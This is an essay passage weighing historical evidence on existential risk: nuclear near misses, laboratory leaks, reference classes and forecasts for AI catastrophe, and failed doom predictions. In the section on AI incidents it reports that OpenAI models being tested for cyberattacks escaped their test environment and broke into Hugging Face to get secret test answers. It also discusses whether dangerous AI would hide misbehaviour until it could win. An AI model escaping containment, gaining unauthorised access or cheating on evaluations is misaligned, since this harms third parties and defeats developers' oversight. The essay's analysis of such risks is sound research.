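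Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, made a simpler calculation. He counted ten past incidents, put the chance of another within a decade at about 28 percent, and gave any such incident a 5 percent chance of escalating. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1.4 percent, but he put the risk at about 2 percent a decade. The table converts the estimates to yearly figures.

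| Source | Event | Central estimate per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's inputs, from Baum and colleagues | Full-scale war from a US–Russian crisis | None | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war from a false alarm | 2% (mean), 0.9% (median) | 0.02–7% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war from Cold War crises and mishaps | 1.3% | 0.2–5.4% |
| Wildeford | Accidental nuclear exchange with at least one death, 2022–2032 | 0.2% | None |

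Lundgren's range comes from halving or doubling all seven of his main assumptions at once. The years without a war rule out little of that range. Barrett's team calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war could reject only risks above 8 percent a year. If the risk had been their mean of 2 percent a year from 1975 until now, the chance of no such war would have been about 36 percent. At 7 percent a year, the top of their range, it would have been about 2.5 percent.

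### Luck or working safeguards?

Lewis and her co-authors think the world has been lucky. They list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and argue that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by ignoring the rules, and that nobody can rely on this again. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war, which suggests that the safeguards work. Gavin (2020) takes a middle position in *How Dangerous?*, writing that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Baum's team compiled 60 incidents but declined to score how close each one came to nuclear war, because experts disagree so much.

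Even the people in charge during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis disagreed about the risk of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. The midpoint of Kennedy's range implies about a 58 percent chance of peace, and Bundy's estimate implies 99 percent. The peaceful outcome therefore favours Bundy's estimate by only 1.7 to 1.

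A series of incidents provides stronger evidence. If each of the 13 incidents on Lewis's list independently had a 50 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it every time would have been 1 in 8,192. At 10 percent each it would have been 25 percent, and at 1 percent each, 88 percent. Alan Phillips, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, listed 20 American mishaps and guessed that there were as many on the Soviet side. He thought each might have had a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, or even 10 percent. The chance of getting through all 40 would have been 67 percent at 1 percent each, but only 1.5 percent at 10 percent each. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the world having repeatedly faced a 50 percent chance of one, but it is compatible with many smaller risks.

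To tell luck from working safeguards, we would have to know where the incidents stopped and why. If the safeguards work, nearly all false alarms should end at an early check that staff carry out according to the rules. If we have survived by luck, many should reach the last barrier and stop there only because a particular person was on duty. The NORAD figures fit working safeguards, since only six of 999 alarms went beyond the first check, but the Norwegian rocket fits luck better because the warning reached Yeltsin.

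Some cases are ambiguous even when the facts are clear. The rule that three officers had to agree was a safeguard, but on the other three submarines in the squadron only two officers had to agree. In 1961 an American bomber accidentally dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* quotes a declassified report, which concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. The switch worked, but nobody would design a bomb to depend on only one.

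Governments could test the human barriers by running unannounced false alarms and counting how many officers pass them on. Petrov's decision was a working safeguard if 19 out of 20 officers in his position would have called the alarm false, and luck if only one in 20 would have. Archives might also show what his superiors would have done with a report of a real attack.

The safeguards seem to work well in peacetime, but less well in a crisis, when leaders have less control over events. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, which their pilots could physically fire without permission. In Barrett's model, crises account for about half of the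 total risk, even though the most likely rate of crises is only one every 50 years and each lasts at most about a month.

### Escapes from laboratories

Near misses in biology matter more for the 5 percent estimates, because the lack of smaller disasters is stronger evidence against a high risk from engineered pandemics. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 began to spread in China and the Soviet Union. Such strains had not circulated among people since 1957, and a virus that had kept spreading would have changed much more. Someone therefore almost certainly released a stored sample by accident, either from a laboratory or through a vaccine trial. The virus spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to the older strains. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people, nearly 0.02 percent of humanity.

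The 1977 pandemic was an actual disaster, and it is the best-established example of a smaller man-made pandemic. If man-made pandemics carried a 3 percent risk of extinction per century, a power law with an exponent of 1 would predict about 140 of them at least this deadly over 80 years, while an exponent of 0.4 would predict about 0.8. One known case is far too few for the higher exponent but fits the lower one well. However, nobody had engineered the 1977 virus to be more dangerous, so it is evidence about how germs escape and spread, not about how deadly an engineered one would be.

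Other escapes killed far fewer people. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer named Janet Parker died after catching the disease at the University of Birmingham, where a laboratory worked with the virus. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Beijing outbreak spread beyond the laboratory and caused nine cases and one death.

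Laboratory containment failed in all of these cases. Vaccination and quarantine stopped the smallpox, and anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person. SARS patients mostly infect others only after they are visibly ill, so health officials could find and isolate them in time. Someone who engineered a pathogen might try to remove these weaknesses, for example by making it resist vaccines or spread before symptoms appear. Past escapes show that containment fails fairly often, but what limited those outbreaks might not limit one caused by an engineered germ.

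### Which incidents become known

Researchers choose near misses after the fact, usually because they are already worried about the danger, and they have to imagine how each incident might have continued. They can easily collect alarming stories and overlook the hundreds of alarms that ended at the first check. Their selection also affects which dangers seem to have had near misses at all. Bennett identified thirteen close calls involving the accidental or unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, but none for the three scenarios of terrorist use he considered.

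Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides real incidents. A commenter on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* pointed out that six of Wildeford's ten incidents mainly concern the United States and the other four involve the Soviet Union or Russia. It is hard to believe that the seven other nuclear states have had none. Scott Sagan, a historian of nuclear accidents, thought that the cases he had found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. Lewis and her co-authors note that countries that release more information can look more accident-prone than they are.

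Even so, more disclosures would not necessarily raise the estimated risk much, because each would also reveal a barrier that held.

Most nuclear near misses also threatened something much less severe than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* notes that estimates of the chance of nuclear war generally cover a conflict of any size. Hellman's inputs give a 2 to 39 percent chance of full-scale war a century, and Metaculus users put the chance that such a war would cause extinction at 2 percent. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of 0.04 to 0.8 percent a century. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is within this range, although it also includes a collapse without recovery. The near misses are therefore compatible with his estimate, but they do not support a 5 percent existential risk from nuclear war. His much higher figures for engineered pandemics and AI need other evidence.

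## What can the record say about AI, which is new?

A technology cannot cause disasters before it is capable of them, a point forum commenters made about engineered pandemics that also applies to AI. No AI system of 1990 could have ended humanity, so the absence of AI disasters in 1990 is not evidence about the risk in 2040. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet who wrote that a river seems huge to someone who has never seen a larger one. The paper argues that analysts have not yet imagined many of the possible disasters from advanced AI, and it proposes writing and refining scenarios systematically so that there is something to assign probabilities to.

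The reply is a good answer to the argument from survival. If AI had posed Hubinger's 10 percent risk per decade since the start of 2025, the chance of getting through the first two years would be about 98 percent.

It is weaker against the argument from missing smaller disasters. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the same danger should already have produced about 21 AI disasters that each killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, or 8 million people, but there have been none. With an exponent of 0.4, the expected number is only 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is 72 percent. So anyone who thinks a danger of this size already exists must also think small AI disasters are not much more common than huge ones.

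A defender of the estimate could instead say that the danger has not started yet. Hubinger seems to hold this view, since he described the risk from current models as low. But a defender could postpone the start after every quiet year, and then no record would ever count against the estimate. To avoid this, the defender should name in advance the AI abilities that would make large disasters possible. Someone who mainly fears AI-assisted germ attacks, for example, could say that the danger starts when AI enables people without training in biology to make a dangerous virus. Quiet years after that point would count against the estimate.

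### Many technologies were new

Steinhardt objects to the reply because novelty is common. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he points out that people have developed many technologies and none has killed 1 percent of humanity within a decade. For a new technology's risk to be far above the base rate, the technology must therefore also have something in common with the things that did cause catastrophes.

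His list of those causes includes famines, epidemics, wars and, for other species, the arrival of new predators. He concludes that a cause of global harm either starts at a very large scale, as a change in climate does, or has a way to reach it. Germs and invasive species reach that scale by copying themselves and by being well adapted to victims that have no defences against them, while human groups reach it by coordinating.

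AI has all of these means of spreading. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and Steinhardt expects that developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150. Like AI, many technologies might reduce famine or make people richer, but almost none can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate. This is why his estimate for the next 25 years is well above the base rate.

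His count of harmless technologies depends on how he assigns blame. Ships brought smallpox to Mexico and factories supplied the armies of both world wars, but his list records these events as an epidemic and two wars. If he also counted technologies that made a disaster possible, the record of new technologies would look much worse.

These features also can't be used to calculate a probability. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s, and the worst of them cost billions of dollars without killing large numbers of people, so the ability to self-replicate does not guarantee a catastrophe. According to Steinhardt's review of extinct species, new predators and germs rarely wipe out a species they depend on, because they decline along with their victims. Today's AI systems depend on people to generate their electricity, make their chips and repair their data centres,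 so an AI system that killed everyone now would soon stop running. This dependence is a reason to expect a lower risk of extinction until machines can do that work, but it offers less protection against a loss of control in which people stay alive.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

The choice of reference class matters more for AI than for war or disease, because AI does not clearly belong to any class with a long record. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compared results from several classes to get a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. A forecaster could then adjust that estimate. The table shows his results for a fifty-year period.

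| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that it drives extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of extinction, given that none has caused it so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that an incident kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
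| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes, with means between about 0.03 and 4 percent. He also estimated the share of the world's resources that AI would control, using cases such as the share of land that humans use and the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. Those means were about 16 to 26 percent. He expects the existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie somewhere between the two sets of figures. A 5 percent existential risk from AI is therefore well within that range.

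The class of threatening inventions is the closest to Steinhardt's objection. Freitas-Groff began with a standard assumption that left the extinction rate fairly open. With that assumption, after n threatening inventions have passed without causing extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will cause it is 0.5/(n + 1). His lowest result, 0.6 percent, comes from a list of about 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.3 percent, from a list of about seven broad categories. If he had instead treated every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, as Barrett's team did for false alarms, the results would have been 1.2 and 11 percent. The length of the list matters far more than the starting assumption, and that length depends on which inventions one thinks would have looked threatening at the time.

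If each of the 81 inventions on the long list had carried an independent extinction risk of 5.5 percent, humanity would have had only a 1 percent chance of surviving them all, so 5 percent is too high as a typical figure for inventions that worry people. With the short list, the same test excludes only rates above about 49 percent. A defender of 5 percent for AI can accept the long list and still argue that AI is much more dangerous than the average invention on it, for example by citing Steinhardt's features.

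None of the other classes is a close match. The figure for intelligent species comes largely from what humans did to other animals, so using it assumes that AI will be to us roughly what we were to mammoths. A recalled car usually has a fault that the maker can repair. Freitas-Groff calls his own extrapolation from AI incidents a poor fit, and he made it before the much more capable systems of 2026 existed.

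Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can always answer with another class. Freitas-Groff replies that the comparison shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate, which makes it modestly useful. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent has to give a lot of weight to intelligent species or to a short list of inventions, while an estimate of 1 in 10,000 requires treating AI much like an asteroid.

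### What AI has done so far

AI systems have a short record of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that lists more than 14,000 entries on AI incidents, according to Globaia. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a surge in harmful incidents as more people use AI. Such counts are poor evidence about large disasters, because a fake video and a fatal crash can each count as one incident, and because reporting has improved.

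According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of recorded incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that did not work well enough fell. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

Few people have died in any single AI failure. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down, but that system followed fixed rules, and most people would not call it AI. In May and June 2026, forecasters still treated an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage as a future event.

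Financial losses are larger but harder to attribute to AI. The FBI recorded nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. AI probably contributed through fake voices and personalised messages, but the total also includes fraud that doesn't require AI.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets, is the closest incident to what AI safety researchers fear. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released, could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse such tasks. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were looking for secret information with which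 to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. *Modal Labs, Hugging Face и куча украденных ключей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 6,280 groups of actions connected with the intrusion, and also mentions a second company, Modal Labs, and stolen keys. Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's automatic systems detected the attack and eventually stopped it. Neither company reported any injuries. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI promised stronger containment and monitoring.

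### Smaller versions or a different kind of harm?

A smaller version of an existential catastrophe would have the same cause but kill far fewer people. Most recorded AI harms do not meet this definition. For example, some criminals use AI as a tool to imitate voices and steal money. A hundred times as much of this crime would mean far more stolen money, but there is no obvious route from there to extinction, so such crimes tell us little about the chance that AI systems take control.

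The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. The models pursued a goal by means OpenAI had not approved and gained access nobody had given them. Those are two of the main steps in the usual account of how people might lose control of AI. But their goal was to get test answers, not lasting power, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards and asked them to look for ways to attack. The damage was also far too small to call a disaster.

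The incident is better compared to an escape from a laboratory. Containment failed, but the models' narrow aim and Hugging Face's defences limited the damage. A more capable system with a broader aim might not have been limited by either. Like a nuclear false alarm, the incident is evidence that one barrier can fail and a later one can hold.

The case bears on the theory that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win. These models broke the rules while people could still catch them, which is what Aird expected of at least some systems. But they do not seem to have had a long-term plan that good behaviour would have protected. If a different system had such a plan and hid it, there would be no incident to record, so the theory survives in a weaker form, in which some AI systems will misbehave early and visibly but others might not.

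Whether a future AI disaster counts as a warning should therefore depend more on its cause than on its death toll. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, described below, forecasters most often expected a major AI harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A power grid failure caused by a bad AI decision could kill thousands of people and still provide little evidence about the risk of takeover, much less than a system that resisted shutdown without killing anyone.

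### Forecasts at several severities

AI has caused no large disasters, so the best available figures for how common AI disasters of different sizes will be are forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about both smaller and larger disasters.

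The smaller one was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least 100 billion dollars of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a roughly 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031.

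The larger one was an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The experts gave this a 0.3 percent chance by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. Their answers depended strongly on how fast AI improves. Their estimate for 2050 was 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything on this scale could happen.

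The institute also collects forecasts from AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading models, each of which does its own research online. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that on 10 September the median chance of an AI catastrophe, using the same threshold of a tenth of humanity, was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent for 2050. AIRO runs weekly, which is probably why Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, puts its figure for 2050 below 5 percent.

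AIRO is not fully independent evidence, because models that search the web can find the human forecasts. The institute trusts the models partly because a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, but that benchmark can only score events whose outcome is known.

A third set of figures looks far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' answers and reasons and could change their own. For each of 24 risks in their own areas, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

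The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments do nothing new. The highest figures were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons. Even with sensible precautions, it still put all 24 risks above 5 percent.

But "catastrophic" in that study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. The other two sets use a number of deaths about 800 times as large. The study also warns that its levels may not be comparable across kinds of harm, and that its panel is made up of AI risk specialists with no track record of accurate forecasting.

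The table compares the chances of smaller and larger disasters. The last column gives the power-law exponent that would connect them if both thresholds were defined only by deaths. The calculation first converts each chance into an expected number of events. The last two rows combine answers from different forecasters, so they are only a rough guide.

| Smaller disaster | Chance | AI catastrophe killing 10% of humanity | Chance | Ratio of chances | Implied exponent |
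|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion, by 2050 (institute's experts) | 62% | By 2050 (same experts) | 2% | 31 | 0.23 |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion, by 2031 (institute's experts) | 16% | By 2030 (same experts) | 0.3% | 52 | 0.24 |
| A million deaths, $100 billion or similar, by 2030 (MIT panel, dangerous capabilities) | 21.5% | By 2030 (institute's experts) | 0.3% | 72 | 0.65 |
| Same (MIT panel) | 21.5% | By 2030 (AIRO) | 0.47% | 46 | 0.59 |

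In the first row, the larger disaster kills about 16 million times as many people as the smaller one but is only 31 times less likely. Steinhardt's exponent of 1 for wars, famines and epidemics would suggest a far larger difference in likelihood. The true exponents for deaths should be lower still, because a purely financial disaster can count as the smaller event but not as the larger one.

The experts therefore seem to believe that AI disasters, when they happen, are unusually likely to be enormous. If so, the lack of AI disasters so far is hardly surprising. This shows that their views are consistent but not that they are right, because the low exponent comes from the same people whose estimates are in dispute. A sceptic can accept the 62 percent, apply an exponent of 1, and conclude that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 1 in 17 million. Nobody has enough data on AI disasters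 to tell which exponent is correct.

The different thresholds also don't fully explain the gap between the two expert panels. The institute's smaller event should be easier to reach, because it requires only 50 deaths, against a million in the MIT study, and the financial threshold is the same. Yet the institute's experts gave it about a 16 percent chance by 2031, while the MIT panel gave one risk alone a 21.5 percent chance by 2030. Some of the difference may come from harms such as the loss of democratic rights, which only the MIT study counts, and from losses that build up gradually without any single event. The rest is probably disagreement. The MIT experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and specialists may worry more about their own subjects.

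### What the years to 2030 can show

Nobody could score a forecast of extinction as correct, because nobody would be left, and if the forecast covers a century, nobody can score it as wrong until the century ends. Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is useful, but he sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can observe those losses and may learn something from them about larger risks.

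A forecast also has to be reasonably high for a quiet period to test it. The absence of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 would favour a forecast of 0.3 percent over one of 3 percent by only about 1.03 to 1. The MIT panel's figures are much easier to test. If its estimates are right, an average of at least 1.8 of the 18 most worrying risks should cause catastrophic harm by September 2030. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them does is at most 0.9^18, or 15 percent. They are probably linked, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and the panel did not estimate the chance that at least one occurs. But the chance of none cannot be higher than 78.5 percent, because the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 percent.

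People will probably still dispute the result. They can count deaths and dollars, though they may disagree about whether AI was the cause. It will be much harder to agree on whether the world has suffered a "global breakdown of truth and trust", one of the study's examples of catastrophic harm.

Cybercrime will provide an earlier check on the forecasts of the institute's experts. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach 25 billion dollars in 2026 if AI progress is slow and 31 billion if it is rapid. By 2031, they expected losses to reach 46 billion with slow progress and 70 billion with rapid progress. Comparing these forecasts with actual losses will test how well the experts understand one common harm, but it will provide almost no evidence about extinction.

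Even a few smaller disasters would help settle the dispute about the exponent. Suppose ten AI disasters each kill at least 50 people. About six of them should kill at least 500 if the exponent is 0.23, but only one should if it is 1. Ten events would often be enough to tell these two exponents apart, provided the disasters have similar causes. They would not show whether the same pattern continues up to billions of deaths.

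What one can infer about existential risk from the next few years depends on how one thinks AI disasters happen. The table uses invented figures for a reader undecided between three views. A disaster here means AI killing at least a million people, but not everyone, by the end of 2030.

| View of AI | Belief now | Chance of the disaster by 2030 | Belief after quiet years | Belief after the disaster |
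|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary technology | 60% | 0.1% | 61% | 3% |
| Dangerous, but only through a sudden takeover | 20% | 0.1% | 20% | 1% |
| Dangerous, with disasters of many sizes | 20% | 10% | 18% | 96% |

Quiet years would barely change this reader's mind. They would count slightly against the view that AI causes disasters of many sizes, but would not distinguish an ordinary technology from a dangerous one that has not yet had the opportunity to cause harm. A disaster that killed a million people would change the reader's beliefs a great deal, because only one of the three views implies more than a small chance of it. Someone with a higher figure in the third row should learn more from quiet years. If that figure were 50 percent, four quiet years would reduce belief in the view from 20 to about 11 percent.

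A smaller event would be much less informative. An AI error that kills 50 people is about as deadly as a small airliner crash, and all three views allow for accidents of that size. The forecasters who think such an event is more likely than not by 2050 are not necessarily predicting a catastrophe. If AI systems repeatedly escaped their developers' control, that would be more informative, even if nobody died, because a dangerous technology might produce such escapes and an ordinary one should not.

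A few violent years could also change the risk itself. Governments might restrict AI after a frightening disaster, as some of the institute's forecasters expected. The median expert already gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster who raises an estimate after a disaster should therefore also consider how much the response will reduce the remaining danger.

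## How well have warnings and small probabilities fared before?

The argument from failed warnings rests on earlier predictions of ruin, by famine or nuclear war for example, whose deadlines have passed.

### The case from failed prophecy

Critics often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. That would have been at least about 5 percent of humanity. Steinhardt's list of disasters includes no famine from that decade that killed even 0.1 percent.

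The American magazine Reason (2023) collected other examples. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that three quarters of all animal species would die out before 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell expected oil production to peak around 2022 and thought the consequences might include human extinction.

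In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht compares today's AI warnings with Ehrlich's. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) backed fears like Ehrlich's with a computer model called World3, which projected population, resources and pollution. Recht thinks such models give forecasts an "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". In his view, people who fear AI reason in the same way, arguing that machine intelligence is growing exponentially and that everyone will die if this continues. He complains that they want credit for their correct predictions but pass over their wrong ones.

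In *Enlightenment now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) wrote that if predictions of ruinous shortages keep failing, either humanity has had one miraculous escape after another or the reasoning behind the predictions is flawed. He argues that this reasoning overlooks how people respond to scarcity. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, find substitutes and extract what was previously too expensive. This makes his argument stronger than a count of failed predictions, but the explanation does not carry over easily to AI. Rising prices alert everyone who buys oil to a shortage, whereas a dangerous AI system might give no comparable signal. Pinker nevertheless counts annihilation by AI among the threats he likens to "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug", the computer fault that people feared would cause chaos on 1 January 2000.

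Fewer past technologies were expected to end the world than critics sometimes suggest. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the early Industrial Revolution did not bring popular fears that the world would end, and neither did the spread of trains and electric light after 1860. The nearest case was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it. People did fear railway accidents and electric shocks, but those fears are poor precedents for a warning about extinction.

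### What one failed warning can show

Ehrlich made a confident prediction, and events in the 1970s refuted it. Russell's odds gave humanity a 25 percent chance of reaching 2000, so its survival was four times as likely if there was no risk as it was if he was right. That is a good reason to think he was too pessimistic, but not proof.

If a disaster given a 5 percent chance doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence against the warning. A decade without disaster can therefore discredit Ehrlich's confident predictions while barely counting against a more cautious forecaster.

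Some of the warnings that critics cite have not failed yet. *The Limits to Growth* forecast that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072. Palladium's list includes nuclear war and global warming, and Pinker himself considers both dangers real and far from solved.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the worst forecasts never came true. The Y2K bug is more disputed. Companies and governments spent about 100 billion dollars on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker doubts that the repairs were the reason, because many countries and small businesses prepared little and had no trouble either. That comparison is much better evidence than the lack of failures alone, but it isn't conclusive, since those who prepared little may have depended less on old software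 or used programs that others had already repaired.

Experts have also underestimated dangers. For decades people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and both killed on a large scale. Measuring how often warnings are false requires counting the warnings that came true and the disasters that experts missed, because a list of false alarms alone cannot show the rate.

### Does anyone have a large enough set?

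Only a large set of 5 percent warnings could show whether such estimates are generally too high. Pinker comes closest to offering one. He concedes that one failure cannot refute a probabilistic forecast, but cites more than seventy false predictions, collected by the political scientist John Mueller, with deadlines spread over several decades. Pinker takes these as a sign that forecasters are "biased toward scaring people". If seventy independent disasters each had a 5 percent chance of happening, there would indeed be only about a 3 percent chance that none of them did.

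Mueller's collection can't serve as that test because he selected predictions that had failed. Many predictions of this sort also concern the same danger, such as nuclear terrorism, which Pinker notes has never happened despite forty years of expert predictions. And when a confidently predicted attack doesn't happen, we learn that the forecaster was overconfident, but not what happens after a warning of 5 percent.

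The collection does support a weaker conclusion, that readers have more reason to discount a dramatic prediction in a bestseller than a median from an AI Impacts survey. Pinker thinks commentators gain a reputation for seriousness by sounding alarmed, while calm ones seem complacent. If he is right, public warnings are probably more exaggerated than experts' anonymous survey answers.

A proper test of past warnings would need a list of dangers drawn up before the outcomes were known, with a probability and deadline for each. No such list seems to exist for existential risks. There are only a few cases in which scientists estimated the probability of a disaster, and some more recent forecasting tournaments.

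### When scientists put numbers on disaster

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the atomic bomb feared that its heat might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. They could not test this by experiment, so they relied on calculations. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton for a 1959 article. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later denied that there had been any such probability, saying that ignition was impossible.

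The first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere, but that does not show who was right, because both men expected that outcome, as would someone who had put the risk at 5 percent. The same is true of the particle colliders. Even a hundred such experiments without a disaster would not test 5 percent warnings, because nobody in charge of them believed the risk was anywhere near that high.

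In the 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that this might create deadly new germs, but they could not calculate the risk. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some of the experiments, and researchers complied. A conference in 1975 allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules, which the authorities later relaxed. Berg recalled in 2015 that the committee members had privately thought there was little or no risk, but nobody could say it was zero. In 2007 he had said that they overestimated the risks because they had no data.

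AI researchers today are closer to Berg's position than to Compton's, because they have no accepted theory for calculating the risk. Their estimates may be high partly because nobody can rule the danger out. That is a reason to distrust the 5 percent figure, but not to replace it with three in a million. The physicists could defend that number only because they understood the relevant physics.

The physicist Enrico Fermi gave a number much closer to 5 percent. In 1939 he said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, the process behind the atomic bomb. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. In December 1942 Fermi directed the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago.

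Fermi's estimate may have been sound, since one in ten such possibilities should come true. His success in building the reactor doesn't show that 10 percent warnings typically come true more often than that. People retell the story because the unlikely thing happened, and nobody collects the remote possibilities that came to nothing. The story does show how badly words can convey a risk. Most people would take "remote" to mean far less than 10 percent, so an expert who calls an AI catastrophe a remote possibility might have in mind a number that would alarm them.

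### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2022 and 2023 that the wording of a question greatly changed people's estimates of extinction risk. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes the institute's description. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median answers were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

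The answer given as a percentage was about 750,000 times the answer given as "1 in X" odds, and for AI it was 600,000 times as high. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or had in mind. People who think in percentages usually think of numbers between 1 and 99, while "1 in X" reminds them of lotteries.

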